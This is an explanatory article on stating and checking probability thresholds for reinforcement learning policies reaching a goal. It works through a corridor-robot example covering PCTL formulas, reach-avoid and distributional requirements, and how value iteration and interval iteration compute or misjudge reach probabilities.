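# Probability thresholds on reaching a good state as specifications for reinforcement learning policies

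## What is a run, and where does the chance in it come from?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program to act over a series of steps. The program tries actions and receives numerical rewards, and the training procedure adjusts it to collect more reward. The result is a policy, a rule that picks an action in each situation, and this rule is often a neural network. Anyone who wants to rely on a policy will want to know whether it succeeds at its task. In noisy surroundings, the answer is how often it succeeds, so a natural requirement is a minimum frequency, such as "at least 95 percent of runs must reach a good state". A run is one complete execution of the policy from a start state, and a good state is any state that counts as success.

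Good test results alone do not show that a policy meets such a requirement. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that neural policies can behave unsafely under rare conditions, and that a policy which looks sound at every step may still fail over a long run as small errors build up. A firmer conclusion requires an exact account of what a run is and what makes runs differ.

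### States, actions and policies

Sutton and Barto, in their textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, divide the world into an agent, which picks actions, and an environment, which is everything else. At each step the agent receives a description of the current situation, called the state, and picks an action. One step later the environment returns a new state and a number, called the reward. A policy gives the probability of picking each available action in each state, and a run is the resulting sequence of states and actions. Other authors call a run a trajectory, path, trace or episode, and call a policy a strategy, controller or scheduler.

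Sutton and Barto count a robot's motors, linkages and sensors as part of the environment rather than the agent, because the agent cannot change them at will. A wheel's slipping is therefore part of the environment's behaviour, even though the wheel belongs to the robot.

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard way to describe an environment. It lists the states, the actions available in each, and the probability of every next state given the current state and action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. Sutton and Barto treat this as a condition on how the state is described. For example, if a motor weakens with every attempt, the state has to include the motor's wear.

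A small example will do for most purposes. A robot has to cross a corridor. Its MDP has three states: *start*, where the robot stands at the near end; *goal*, where it has crossed; and *broken*, where it has damaged itself for good. In *start* it can attempt the crossing fast or slow, with these probabilities:

| Action in *start* | Reaches *goal* | Ends up *broken* | Stays in *start* |
|---|---|---|---|
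| fast | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| slow | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.69 |

The policy "fast" always takes the fast action and the policy "slow" always takes the slow one. By the Markov assumption, the tenth attempt has the same odds as the first.

The table alone does not give a probability of crossing. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues stress in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems* that one can assign probabilities to runs only after every open choice has been resolved. The policy resolves these choices. Once an MDP is combined with a policy, only chance remains, and the result is a Markov chain, a set of states with one probability for each possible step between them. The chain's probability of going from one state to another is the sum, over all actions, of the policy's probability of picking the action times the environment's probability of the move under that action. A policy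 that uses memory, such as "go slow once a fast attempt has failed", also gives a Markov chain, but the chain's states must then record the contents of the memory as well as the robot's situation.

### Three sources of chance

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the probability of a trajectory as a product, and the factors show where the chance comes from. Leaving out the randomness of the rewards, which has no bearing on where the robot ends up, the product is

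p₀(s₀) × π(a₀|s₀) × P(s₁|s₀,a₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × P(s₂|s₁,a₁) × …

Here p₀ is the draw of the start state, π is the policy, and P is the environment.

The most familiar source of chance is the environment, through things like slipping wheels, sensor noise and other people in the corridor. The policy can also add chance. "Fast" and "slow" add none because they never vary, but many training methods produce policies that pick actions at random with learned probabilities. The start state may be fixed or random, as in the video games Murphy mentions, which generate a new level for every episode. Theorists tend to assume a single start state. This loses no generality because, as *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (2025) notes, one can always add an artificial first state whose only action leads at random to one of the real start states.

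### From single steps to whole runs

The probability of a run of known length is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Under "fast", the probability that the robot stays put twice and then crosses is 0.06 × 0.06 × 0.90 = 0.00324. But nothing in the table limits the number of attempts, so a run may go on forever. The product is less useful for such runs, because the product of infinitely many factors below one is usually zero.

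We can solve this by assigning probabilities to the finite beginnings of runs. A cylinder set is the set of all infinite runs that share a given finite beginning. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) assigns it a probability equal to the product of the policy's and the environment's probabilities along that beginning. These values determine the probability of every event built from cylinder sets, including events with no fixed length, such as "the robot crosses sooner or later". The probability of that event is the reach probability, which *Specification-Guided Path Shortcutting for Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking* (2026) defines as the total probability of all paths from the initial state that reach the target.

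The construction requires every run to continue indefinitely, but the robot's task ends once it has crossed. Absorbing states solve this problem. An absorbing state leads back to itself with probability 1, so the run never leaves it, and by convention it yields no further reward. *Goal* and *broken* are both absorbing. Every run is then infinite, and "the run ends" means exactly that it enters an absorbing state. A real robot might wander out of the goal again, but only the first arrival matters for a requirement about reaching the goal, so good states can be treated as absorbing even where they are not.

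Now the reach probability of "fast" is a matter of adding up. The robot crosses on the first attempt with probability 0.90, on the second with 0.06 × 0.90 = 0.054, and on the third with 0.00324. No run belongs to two of these groups, so the probabilities add: 0.95724 after three attempts, with very little still to come. The terms form a geometric series, each 0.06 times the one before, and its sum is

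0.90 / (1 − 0.06) = 0.90 / 0.94 = 0.957.

A shorter method is to let x be the unknown reach probability and look one step ahead. With probability 0.90 the robot is at the goal and has succeeded. With probability 0.04 it is broken and cannot succeed. With probability 0.06 it is back in *start*, where, by the Markov assumption, its probability of reaching the goal is again x. So x = 0.90 + 0.06x, which gives x = 0.90/0.94 = 0.957, as before. For "slow" the equation is x = 0.30 + 0.69x, so x = 0.30/0.31 = 0.968. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, work a similar example both ways. A device tries to send a message, and at each step it succeeds with probability 0.98, fails with probability 0.01 and waits with probability 0.01. The probability that it succeeds without failing first is 0.98/0.99 = 98/99.

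"Slow" comes out ahead even though it gets across on fewer than a third of its attempts, because an attempt that leaves the robot in *start* only uses up time. The probability of eventually reaching *goal* depends on how the remaining attempts divide between *goal* and *broken*, and that ratio is 30 to 1 for "slow" and 22.5 to 1 for "fast". However, "slow" needs about 3.2 attempts on average to leave *start*, while "fast" needs 1/0.94, or about 1.06, so a limit on the number of steps could easily reverse the order. The robot could in principle stay in *start* forever, but the probability of this is zero under either policy. Even for "slow", the chance of still being there after twenty attempts is about 0.0006.

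Both figures assume a fixed start state and a policy that makes no random choices, and they can change if either is random. Suppose the robot tosses a fair coin before each attempt, going fast on heads and slow on tails. Its chance per attempt is then 0.60 of crossing, 0.025 of breaking and 0.375 of staying, so its reach probability is 0.60/0.625 = 0.96. If it tosses the coin only once, before the first attempt, and sticks with the result, its reach probability is the average of the two policies' probabilities, about 0.963. Now suppose the start state is random, and one robot in a hundred is already broken when the run begins. The reach probability of "fast" drops to 0.99 × 0.957 = 0.948, which misses a threshold of 0.95 even though neither the policy nor the corridor has changed. A specification can avoid depending on how the start state is drawn by requiring the threshold from every start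 state separately, as *An agent design with goal reaching guarantees for enhancement of learning* (Osinenko, Yaremenko and colleagues, 2024) does.

### Why not simply maximise reward?

Reinforcement learning usually aims to maximize expected total reward. Sutton and Barto proposed the reward hypothesis, that everything we mean by goals can be well thought of in this way. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out which conditions a set of goals must satisfy for the hypothesis to hold, without confirming or refuting it outright.

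If the robot receives a reward of 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise, its expected total reward equals its probability of reaching the goal, because the average reward over runs is the share that succeed. A threshold on that probability is therefore a threshold on expected reward. Maximising this reward would pick "slow", whereas the threshold only separates policies that pass from those that fail. Both policies pass at 0.95, but only "slow" passes at 0.96.

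In practice, people rarely maximise that plain reward. Most methods discount it, multiplying a reward by a factor slightly below one for every step of delay. Murphy notes that this generally pushes a policy to reach its goal sooner. With a factor of 0.99 per step, "fast" is worth 0.90/(1 − 0.99 × 0.06) = 0.957 and "slow" only 0.30/(1 − 0.99 × 0.69) = 0.947, so a discount of one percent is enough to rank "fast" higher even though it breaks more robots.

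Choosing the reward more carefully does not always fix this. Szepesvári's blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) looks at problems where one quantity must stay above a limit while another is optimized, such as a robot that must maintain a success rate while keeping its running costs low. It shows that combining the two quantities into a single reward does not work in general, even with carefully chosen weights.

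The corridor shows why. Say that the robot must succeed with probability at least 0.96 and should need as few attempts as possible. "Fast" falls short. "Slow" passes, at 3.2 attempts on average. Tossing a coin before each attempt passes exactly, at 1.6, and no policy that passes needs fewer. Now try to get the coin-tossing policy out of a single reward, 1 for arriving minus some price per attempt. If the price is below 1/210, "slow" is best, and if it is above, "fast" is. At exactly 1/210 all three policies come out equal, so maximising the reward gives no reason to prefer the coin to "fast", which breaks the requirement. The limit has to remain a separate condition. (How to train a policy under such a condition is a further problem.)

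### Why not demand that every run succeed?

A stricter specification than a threshold sets a requirement that every run must meet. Classical model checking, the exhaustive analysis of a system's model, tests such requirements. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes it as either confirming that every execution satisfies the specification or returning a counterexample. For the corridor robot, a counterexample takes one step, from *start* to *broken*. The robot fails the requirement even though this happens in only 4 percent of first attempts under "fast" and 1 percent under "slow". Any system in which noise can ever cause a failure will also fail it, and that includes most machines that move about in the world. The all-runs requirement is better suited to environments that follow fixed rules without noise, as in the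 navigation example that Marzari and colleagues use to introduce it.

Even a robot that never broke could fail a requirement that every run succeed, because staying in *start* forever would still be a possible run, though one of probability zero. Kwiatkowska and colleagues make the same point with a coin tossed until it shows tails. "Tails comes up in every run" is false, because an endless row of heads is possible, but "tails comes up with probability 1" is true. Even a threshold of 100 percent is therefore weaker than requiring success in every run.

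The best action can depend on which of these requirements one chooses. Randour, Raskin and Sankur (2014), in *Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem*, give the example of an employee travelling to work. The car is fastest on average, at 33 minutes, but takes 71 in heavy traffic. If he wants to arrive within 40 minutes on at least 95 percent of days, he should take the train. It is on time nine times in ten, and when it is late, a three-minute wait is enough nine times in ten, so he has a 99 percent chance of arriving within 40 minutes. But the train can be late several times in a row, so the journey has no maximum time. If he wants the lowest maximum time that holds every day, he should take the bicycle, which always takes 45 minutes.

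## What exactly does "at least 95 percent of runs reach a good state" say?

Two engineers could accept this sentence and still disagree about whether the corridor robot meets it. Perhaps only one of them assumes a time limit. One might be thinking of a robot at the near end of the corridor, while the other means any robot that someone might switch on, including a damaged one. A formal notation makes most of these differences visible because each version of the requirement needs a different formula.

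### The formula

The usual notation is probabilistic computation tree logic, or PCTL, which Hansson and Jonsson published in 1994. In PCTL the requirement is

P≥0.95 [ F good ]

and it is easiest to read from the inside out. *Good* is a label, a statement that is either true or false in any given state. For the corridor robot it is true in *goal* and nowhere else. F stands for "eventually" and turns the label into a condition on runs: a run satisfies F good if at least one of its states is good. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) writes the same condition as a set, which contains every run s₀a₀s₁a₁… with some state sᵢ in the target set G. The P operator then leads back from runs to states. P≥0.95 [F good] is true in a state s if the runs that start in s satisfy F good with probability at least 0.95.

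PCTL has only a few other operators. "X a" requires a to be true in the next state, and "G a" requires it in every state of the run. "a U b", read "a until b", requires b to become true at some point and a to be true in every state before that. "F good" is shorthand for "true U good".

Katoen, in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, presents P as the probabilistic counterpart of the operators for "on every run" and "on some run" in CTL, an older logic. He also stresses that a PCTL formula is either satisfied or not. The reach probability of "fast" is 0.957, and the formula only checks whether it is at least 0.95. The model checker PRISM, a program that computes such probabilities from a model, can report either the verdict or the probability. PRISM's *Property Specification* explains that P>=0.95 [F "goal"] returns true or false, while P=? [F "goal"] returns the probability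 itself.

Comparing the probability with a threshold discards information, since a robot that never failed would get the same result at 0.95 as "fast". But the comparison gives a definite rule for accepting or rejecting a policy, which the probability alone does not provide. The choice of inequality matters when the probability equals the threshold. The robot that tosses a coin before every attempt reaches the goal with probability exactly 0.96, so it satisfies P≥0.96 [F goal] but not P>0.96 [F goal].

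PRISM also accepts the formula for an MDP with the choice of actions left open, but a lower bound must then hold for every possible policy. In the corridor, the worst policy is always to go fast, and it still meets the 0.95 bound, so P≥0.95 [F goal] is true of the MDP. P≥0.96 [F goal] is false of the MDP, even though "slow" satisfies it. Finding out whether any policy reaches 0.96 requires computing the maximum probability over policies, which is 0.968. Checking a single trained policy means applying the formula to that policy's Markov chain.

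### Which start states count

Since the formula is true or false in a state, a requirement on a policy has to settle which states it must be true in. Under "fast", P≥0.95 [F goal] is true in *start* and, trivially, in *goal*, but false in *broken*. There are two common ways to deal with several possible start states:

- per start: Prₛ(F good) ≥ 0.95 for every possible start state s
- average over starts: Σₛ μ₀(s) × Prₛ(F good) ≥ 0.95

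Here Prₛ is the probability over runs from s, and μ₀(s) is the probability that a run begins in s. Suppose one robot in two hundred is already broken when its run begins. The average for "fast" is then 0.995 × 0.957 = 0.953, which meets the 95 percent threshold. The per-start version fails, because a broken robot has no chance of reaching a good state under any policy.

PRISM uses the per-start version by default. According to PRISM's *Syntax And Semantics*, when a model has several initial states, a threshold is true only if every one of them meets it, and a query for the probability returns the range of values. A user can request an average instead, but PRISM's averaging filter weights all initial states equally. With *start* and *broken* as the two initial states, it would return 0.479 for "fast". That average is of little use if broken robots are rare, so the user would have to supply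 realistic weights.

Work on formal guarantees tends to use the per-start version. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) requires a policy to meet the threshold from every initial state in a given set. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the set of states from which a given policy meets the threshold. At 0.96, this set contains only *goal* under "fast", and both *start* and *goal* under "slow". The paper also defines the largest such set, which contains every state from which at least one policy meets the threshold. The training objective requires the policy to meet the threshold inside this largest set and to make the probability as high as possible outside it. That way, a start from which no policy can meet the threshold doesn't rule out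 every policy.

### How long the robot may take

F good has no time limit. The bounded version, F≤k good, requires reaching a good state within k steps, where k is called the horizon. For the corridor robot, the probability of crossing within k steps is the sum of the first k terms of the geometric series, which is 0.90 × (1 − 0.06ᵏ)/0.94 for "fast" and 0.30 × (1 − 0.69ᵏ)/0.31 for "slow".

| Steps allowed | fast | slow |
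|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.954 | 0.507 |
| 5 | 0.957 | 0.816 |
| 10 | 0.957 | 0.944 |
| 11 | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| 13 | 0.957 | 0.960 |
| no limit | 0.957 | 0.968 |

"Fast" meets the 0.95 threshold from the second step on. "Slow" is still far below it after five steps and needs eleven steps to meet it. "Slow" has the higher probability only from the thirteenth step on.

A deadline can also change what the best policy looks like. With five steps left, the best plan is to go slow for the first three attempts and fast for the last two. This succeeds with probability 0.963, better than either fixed policy, because the robot takes the safer action while it still has time. The robot can follow this plan only if its state includes the number of steps left.

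An unbounded threshold, one with no horizon, does not limit how long the robot can take. If the robot could also stand still, and did so in 999 of every 1,000 steps on average, going fast in the other, its reach probability would still be 0.957, but it would take more than a thousand steps on average to finish. Žikelić and colleagues nevertheless consider the unbounded version an advance, because earlier methods for noisy systems were mostly limited to a fixed number of steps or to systems with polynomial equations. Which version suits a given robot depends on whether a late arrival is still useful. PRISM also accepts windows, such as F[10,20], for tasks where arriving too early counts as failure.

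### States to avoid on the way

In the corridor, a robot that reaches the goal cannot have broken first, because *broken* is absorbing. Now suppose that a technician repairs every broken robot and returns it to *start*. Every robot then gets across sooner or later, and the probability of F goal rises to 1 under both policies, however many robots break on the way. If breaking is itself unacceptable, the formula has to rule it out:

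P≥0.95 [ ¬broken U goal ]

where ¬ means "not". Under "fast" this has probability 0.957 with or without the technician.

Such a requirement is called reach-avoid. Žikelić and colleagues define a run as successful if it is in the target set at some time t and has not been in the unsafe set at any time up to t. The threshold p applies to this combined event. Plain reachability is the special case in which the unsafe set is empty. Pan and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that must reach a warehouse loading dock without hitting any workers, and should use as little battery as possible on the way.

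The definition covers a run only until it reaches a good state, so a vehicle that reached the dock and then ran into someone would count as a success. This omission is harmless if the task ends on arrival, but important if the task continues.

### After arrival

F good requires a single visit. For the ordinary corridor robot this makes no difference, since it never leaves *goal*. But suppose the far end of the corridor slopes a little, so that at each step a robot in *goal* rolls back to *start* with probability 0.01. Under "fast", several requirements that all pass for "reaching the goal" now come apart:

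| Requirement | Notation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| visits the goal at some time | F goal | 0.957 |
| is at the goal at step 5 | F=5 goal | 0.946 |
| is at the goal at step 100 | F=100 goal | 0.909 |
| reaches the goal and then stays forever | F G goal | 0 |

The last value is zero because a robot that keeps rolling back has to keep crossing, and each crossing risks breaking it, so every robot eventually breaks. The probability that the robot is at the goal is highest at the third step, where it is 0.947, so it never reaches 0.95 at any single step.

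When every run has the same length, "the run ends in a good state" can naturally be read as being at the goal at a fixed step. For tasks such as balancing a pole, where a brief visit to the upright position is worthless, a natural requirement is to reach the goal and stay there. The formula for this, F G goal, places one operator on runs directly inside another. Plain PCTL does not allow this, but PRISM supports it through a richer logic. Staying forever is hard for a noisy system, so a milder version requires the robot to stay for a set number of steps.

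Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025), in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, define a reach-avoid-stay requirement with two thresholds, one for reaching the target set without entering an unsafe state and one for staying there afterwards. In their example, a run enters the target set, leaves, returns and then stays, and the second arrival is the one that counts. Two thresholds are weaker than a single threshold of the same value on doing both. If each is 0.95, 5 percent of runs may fail to arrive safely and a different 5 percent may fail to stay, so the definition guarantees only that 90 percent of runs do both.

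In control theory, "reaching" a goal sometimes means converging to it. Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues (2025), in *A universal policy wrapper with guarantees*, count a run as reaching the goal if its distance from the goal set shrinks towards zero over time. They require this with probability at least 1 − ε from every initial state, so ε = 0.05 corresponds to 95 percent. A run that halves its distance at every step meets this definition without ever arriving. If a run instead passes through the goal and then stays well away from it, it satisfies F good but fails here. Neither requirement therefore implies the other, though "reaches the goal with probability 0.95" could describe both. They also define a stronger property, in which the distance must stay below a bound that falls over time, which gives some control over how quickly the run approaches.

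### 95 percent of runs, of copies, or of the time

"95 percent" may refer to the share of runs that visit a good state at some time. It may also refer to the share of many copies of the system that are in a good state at the same moment, or to the share of its time that a run spends in one. A small system with no noise in its steps separates these. Let it move in a circle through three states, A to B to C and back to A, and let A be the only good one. The results depend on where the copies begin:

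| | Copies begin at A, B or C, equally likely | All copies begin at B |
|---|---|---|
| Copies that visit A at some time | all | all |
| Most copies in A at one moment | a third | all |
| Share of time in A | a third | a third |

If the copies start in random states, every run visits A within two steps, so P≥0.95 [F A] is true from every start. But at any moment, two thirds of the copies are outside A. If all the copies start at B, they move together and are all in A at every third step.

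Visiting a good state is the weakest of these requirements. If 95 percent of copies are in a good state at one moment, then at least 95 percent visit one. The same holds if copies spend 95 percent of their time in good states on average, because a copy that never visits one adds nothing to the average. The differences are hard to see in the original corridor because its goal is absorbing, so every copy that has crossed is still at the goal. A small difference remains even there, because the coin-tossing robot reaches the goal with probability exactly 0.96, but the share of copies that have arrived approaches 96 percent without reaching it at any step.

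The copies matter in their own right when the system is a swarm. *Certified Policy Verification and Synthesis for MDPs under Distributional Reach-avoidance Properties* (Akshay, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) describes a swarm of robots that must get past obstacles. At some step, at least 90 percent of the robots must be in the target area, and at every earlier step, no more than 10 percent may be in the restricted cells. To express this, the paper tracks the swarm's distribution over the states, μ₀, μ₁, μ₂ and so on, instead of individual runs. The policy succeeds if some μᵢ lies in a target set of distributions and every earlier one lies in a safe set.

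For reaching a target, this is stricter than a condition on runs, because the robots must be there at the same time. It is more lenient when the goal is to avoid restricted cells. In one grid these cells form a narrow passage, and the whole swarm may go through it as long as at most a tenth is inside at once. A condition that at most 10 percent of runs ever enter those cells would forbid this.

Neither PCTL nor its extension PCTL* can express such requirements, which are also much harder to check. Akshay and colleagues note that even with a fixed policy and a single starting distribution, deciding whether exactly a quarter of the copies will ever be in a certain state at once is as hard as the Skolem problem, which asks whether a particular entry in the powers of a given matrix ever becomes zero. When they wrote, nobody knew whether any algorithm could always answer that question. Their method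 therefore searches for a proof of a restricted form, which consists of a set of safe distributions that the swarm cannot leave before it reaches the target, and a quantity that is never negative in that set and falls by at least 1 at each step until the target is reached. Since such a quantity cannot keep falling, the swarm must reach the target. Their prototype found proofs for all seven systems with a fixed policy, and both a policy and a proof in three of the five cases where it had to look for both. *Omega-regular Verification and Control for Distributional Specifications in MDPs* (Akshay, Neysari and Žikelić, 2025) extends the approach to repeated conditions, such as the requirement that at least 24.9 percent of the copies be in a certain state at infinitely many steps.

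Probabilities and shares are easy to confuse here because the same numbers can describe either. *Chance and Mass Interpretations of Probabilities in Markov Decision Processes (Extended Version)* (Tsai, Phalakarn et al., 2025) distinguishes "chance", where a probability works like a coin toss, from "mass", where it is the share of a quantity that goes each way. In the paper's example, a policy picks action a with probability 0.4 and action b with probability 0.6. Action a leads to state q₁ with probability 0.5, and action b with probability 0.1. If all these probabilities are chances, the system ends up in q₁ with probability 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26, whereas if all are masses, 26 percent of the quantity is certain to end up there. If the policy divides the quantity between the two actions, but each action sends its whole portion to a random state, the entire quantity ends up in q₁ only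 when both actions lead there, which happens with probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

They compare the mixed case to a gambler who splits his money between games. The reverse mixture also occurs, as when an examiner picks one problem set at random for all candidates and fixed shares of the candidates then get each grade. For a fleet of corridor robots, reading 0.957 as the share that arrives makes sense if the robots' outcomes are independent. If one event decided every robot's outcome, the whole fleet would arrive with probability 0.957, and otherwise no robot would.

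PRISM has a separate operator for the share of time, S, which gives the long-run probability of being in a given kind of state. It too averages over runs. Applied to the original corridor under "fast", it returns 0.957, because the robot eventually stays at the goal in 95.7 percent of runs and never does in the rest. A machine that cycled through twenty states, nineteen of them good, would score 0.95, and every run would spend 95 percent of its time in good states. The machine would therefore meet a requirement that each run spend at least 95 percent of its time in good states, but the robot would not.

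### Thresholds inside thresholds

A formula that is true or false in each state can serve as a label, just like *good*. It can therefore stand inside another formula. Take the sloping corridor again, where a robot at the goal rolls back with probability 0.01 per step, and consider

P≥0.95 [ F≤5 P≥0.90 [ G≤10 goal ] ]

The inner formula is true in states from which the robot stays at the goal for the next ten steps with probability at least 0.90. In *goal* that probability is 0.99¹⁰ = 0.904, so the formula is true there. It is false in *start* and *broken* because the robot is not at the goal in those states. The outer formula therefore requires the robot to reach *goal* within five steps with probability at least 0.95. "Fast" does this with probability 0.957, so the whole formula is true.

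About 87 percent of robots (0.957 × 0.904), not 95 percent, arrive within five steps and then stay for the ten steps after their first arrival. The nested formula requires that most runs reach a state from which success is likely, and some of those runs will still fail.

Nesting also makes the yes-or-no comparison more abrupt. Raising the inner threshold from 0.90 to 0.91 makes the inner formula false in *goal*, the only state that satisfied it. The probability compared with 0.95 in the outer formula then drops from 0.957 to zero, although the robot behaves as before.

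## How is the probability computed when the environment's rules are known?

The corridor robot example required only one equation. A realistic model has thousands or millions of states, each with an unknown reach probability that can depend on those of other states, so the equations have to be solved together. Probabilistic model checking is the standard way to do this. A model checker takes a complete MDP, a policy and a formula, builds the Markov chain that the policy induces, and uses it to compute the probability.

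### From the chain to the equations

The checker first uses graph search to find states whose reach probability is 0 or 1. It follows transitions backwards from the good states. Any state it doesn't find has no path to a good state, so its reach probability is 0. The checker then searches backwards from these probability-0 states, without passing through good ones. Any state this second search doesn't find can't reach a probability-0 state before reaching a good state, so in a finite chain its reach probability is 1. Both searches depend only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. In the corridor, they give *broken* the value 0 and *goal* the value 1, so only the value for *start* still has to be calculated.

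Each remaining state gets an equation like the one for the corridor, in which its reach probability is the average of its successors' values, weighted by the transition probabilities. For all these states together, the equations are

x = Px + v, or (I − P)x = v,

where P contains the probabilities of moving between undecided states and v the probabilities of moving straight to a state with value 1. Haddad and Monmege (2016), in *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs*, prove that this system has exactly one solution, because a run almost never stays among the undecided states forever.

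The graph search also rules out wrong answers. *Broken* leads only to itself, so its equation is x = x, which any number solves. If we set it to 1, the equation for *start* becomes x = 0.90 + 0.04 + 0.06x, which gives x = 1. Without the search, the equations would allow a solution in which every robot reaches the goal, even from *broken*. The true reach probabilities are the smallest solution, and fixing the states that cannot reach the goal at 0 removes all the others.

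### Best and worst cases

Sometimes a model leaves choices open, because nobody has fixed a policy yet or because the environment may respond to an action in several ways whose probabilities nobody knows. The checker then finds the best or worst case by putting a maximum or minimum into the equations. The corridor's best case, 0.968, is the solution of

x = max(0.90 + 0.06x, 0.30 + 0.69x),

and the worst case, 0.957, is the solution with a minimum instead. Just as a lower threshold has to hold for the minimum, an upper threshold has to hold for the maximum, as *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021) sets out. When there is no time limit, a policy without memory or randomness always attains the best value, and another such policy the worst.

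When maximising, the equation can have more than one solution. Suppose the robot may also wait in *start*, which leaves it there. The equation becomes x = max(0.90 + 0.06x, 0.30 + 0.69x, x), and every number from 0.968 to 1 solves it. *Start* with the waiting action is an end component, a set of states in which some policy can keep the run forever. The graph search does not remove the extra solutions because the best value is neither 0 nor 1. Haddad and Monmege merge each end component into one state and delete the actions that stay inside it, which in the corridor only deletes waiting. For the worst case, they give the states in end components the value 0, since a policy that waits forever never arrives.

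*Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) compares three common ways to solve the resulting equations. Linear programming gives exact answers, but often performs worse than the other methods beyond a few thousand states. Strategy iteration, which repeatedly evaluates a policy and improves it, is also exact, but people use it less because it scales less well. Value iteration only approximates the answer, but it is the default in PRISM and Storm, another widely used model checker.

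### How value iteration can mislead

Value iteration starts with 1 for the good states and 0 for all others, then repeatedly replaces each undecided state's value with the weighted average of its successors' values. After k rounds, a state's value is the probability of reaching a good state from it within k steps. The values never exceed the true probabilities, and the program usually stops when a round changes no value by more than a small amount.

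A robot that hardly moves might, at each step, stay in *start* with probability 0.999, reach *goal* with probability 0.00095 and break with probability 0.00005. Its probability of eventually reaching *goal* is 0.00095/0.001 = 0.95. The first round of value iteration raises the value of *start* from 0 to 0.00095. A program that stops once changes fall below 0.001 would stop here and report 0.00095, a thousandth of the true value.

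The rule fails because a small change only shows that the values are moving slowly. For this robot, the remaining error is always 999 times the last change. A stricter rule reduces the error without revealing how large it is:

| Stop when the change is below | Rounds | Reported value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.00095 |
| 0.001 of the current value | 694 | 0.476 |
| 0.000001 | about 6,850 | 0.949 |

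Even the last result gives the wrong verdict on a threshold of 0.95, which the robot meets exactly.

Because value iteration approaches the true value from below, this error may make it reject a policy that meets a requirement to reach a good state, but, rounding aside, it will not accept one that fails. For a limit on bad outcomes, the opposite is true, and it may accept a policy that exceeds the limit. This robot eventually breaks in 5 percent of runs, but value iteration with the first rule would give 0.00005, so the robot would pass a limit of 1 percent.

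Real tools have made such errors. Haddad and Monmege tested PRISM on a chain of 21 states. A run starts in the middle, and at each step it has an even chance of moving one state closer to an end or falling back to the middle. By symmetry, it reaches a given end first with probability 0.5. With a tolerance of 0.001, PRISM stopped after 10 rounds and returned 0.000977. With a tolerance relative to the current value, it returned 0.198 after 780 rounds. Both times it reported that the computation had converged. In *Sound Value Iteration*, Quatmann and Katoen (2018) found an error that is more dangerous because the wrong answer looks plausible. With a tolerance of one in a million, both PRISM and Storm returned 0.7248 when the true value was 0.75.

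### Bounding the answer from both sides

Haddad and Monmege proposed interval iteration as a solution, first in *Reachability in MDPs* (2014). Brázdil and others found the same stopping rule independently. The program runs value iteration twice in parallel, starting every undecided state at 0 in one run and at 1 in the other. The first sequence rises and the second falls, and the true value always lies between them. If the program merges end components beforehand, both sequences converge to the true value, so it can stop when the gap between them is small enough.

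For "fast", the bounds close quickly:

| Round | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9000 | 0.9600 |
| 2 | 0.9540 | 0.9576 |
| 3 | 0.9572 | 0.9575 |

The checker can decide whether the reach probability meets a threshold as soon as the threshold lies outside the interval. After two rounds, the interval lies strictly between 0.95 and 0.96, so "fast" passes at 0.95 and fails at 0.96. But a threshold equal to the true value never leaves the interval. The robot that hardly moves has a reach probability of exactly 0.95, so interval iteration will never settle whether it passes at 0.95.

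Reliable bounds can take many rounds. The gap for the slow-moving robot shrinks by only a thousandth of its size each round, so it takes about 6,900 rounds to fall below 0.001. For the chain of 21 states, Haddad and Monmege's program took 10,548 rounds to return the interval from 0.4995 to 0.5005. Quatmann and Katoen's example took about 300,000 rounds. *Guessing Value Iteration* (2025) notes that, for all existing variants, the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of states in the worst case, and it offers a faster method for Markov chains.

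Quatmann and Katoen get more information from each round by also tracking the probability that a run is still undecided. After k steps, the reach probability is the share of runs that have arrived, plus the share still undecided times their chance of arriving later. To bound that chance, they take the runs starting from each undecided state that are decided within k steps, and compute the share that succeeded. The lowest and highest of these shares are the bounds. The slow-moving robot has only one undecided state, so the two bounds coincide. After one step the share is 0.00095/0.001 = 0.95, so a single round gives the exact reach probability, 0.00095 + 0.999 × 0.95 = 0.95. The gain is smaller on larger models, with an average speed-up of about 20 percent in their experiments.

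### Results that others can check

Interval iteration is mathematically sound, but rounding errors and bugs can make a program that implements it return wrong results. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) deals with this by proving the program correct. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) instead has the model checker output a certificate, a small set of numbers that a much simpler program can check.

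To certify an upper bound, the checker assigns each state a candidate value and applies one round of value iteration. If no value rises, every candidate is a valid upper bound, because the true values are the smallest solution of the equations. For "fast", a candidate of 0.96 in *start* passes, because the round lowers it to 0.90 + 0.06 × 0.96 = 0.9576.

For a lower bound, the test is reversed, and one round must not reduce any claimed value. A claim of 0.95 in *start* passes, because one round gives 0.90 + 0.06 × 0.95 = 0.957, which is higher. But the false claim that every state has the value 1 would also pass this test, for the same reason that the equations had too many solutions. The certificate therefore also includes an upper bound on each state's distance from the goal, which must be finite wherever the claimed value is above 0. *Goal* has distance 0 and *start* has distance 1. *Broken*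 has no path to the goal, so its distance is infinite and its value must be 0.

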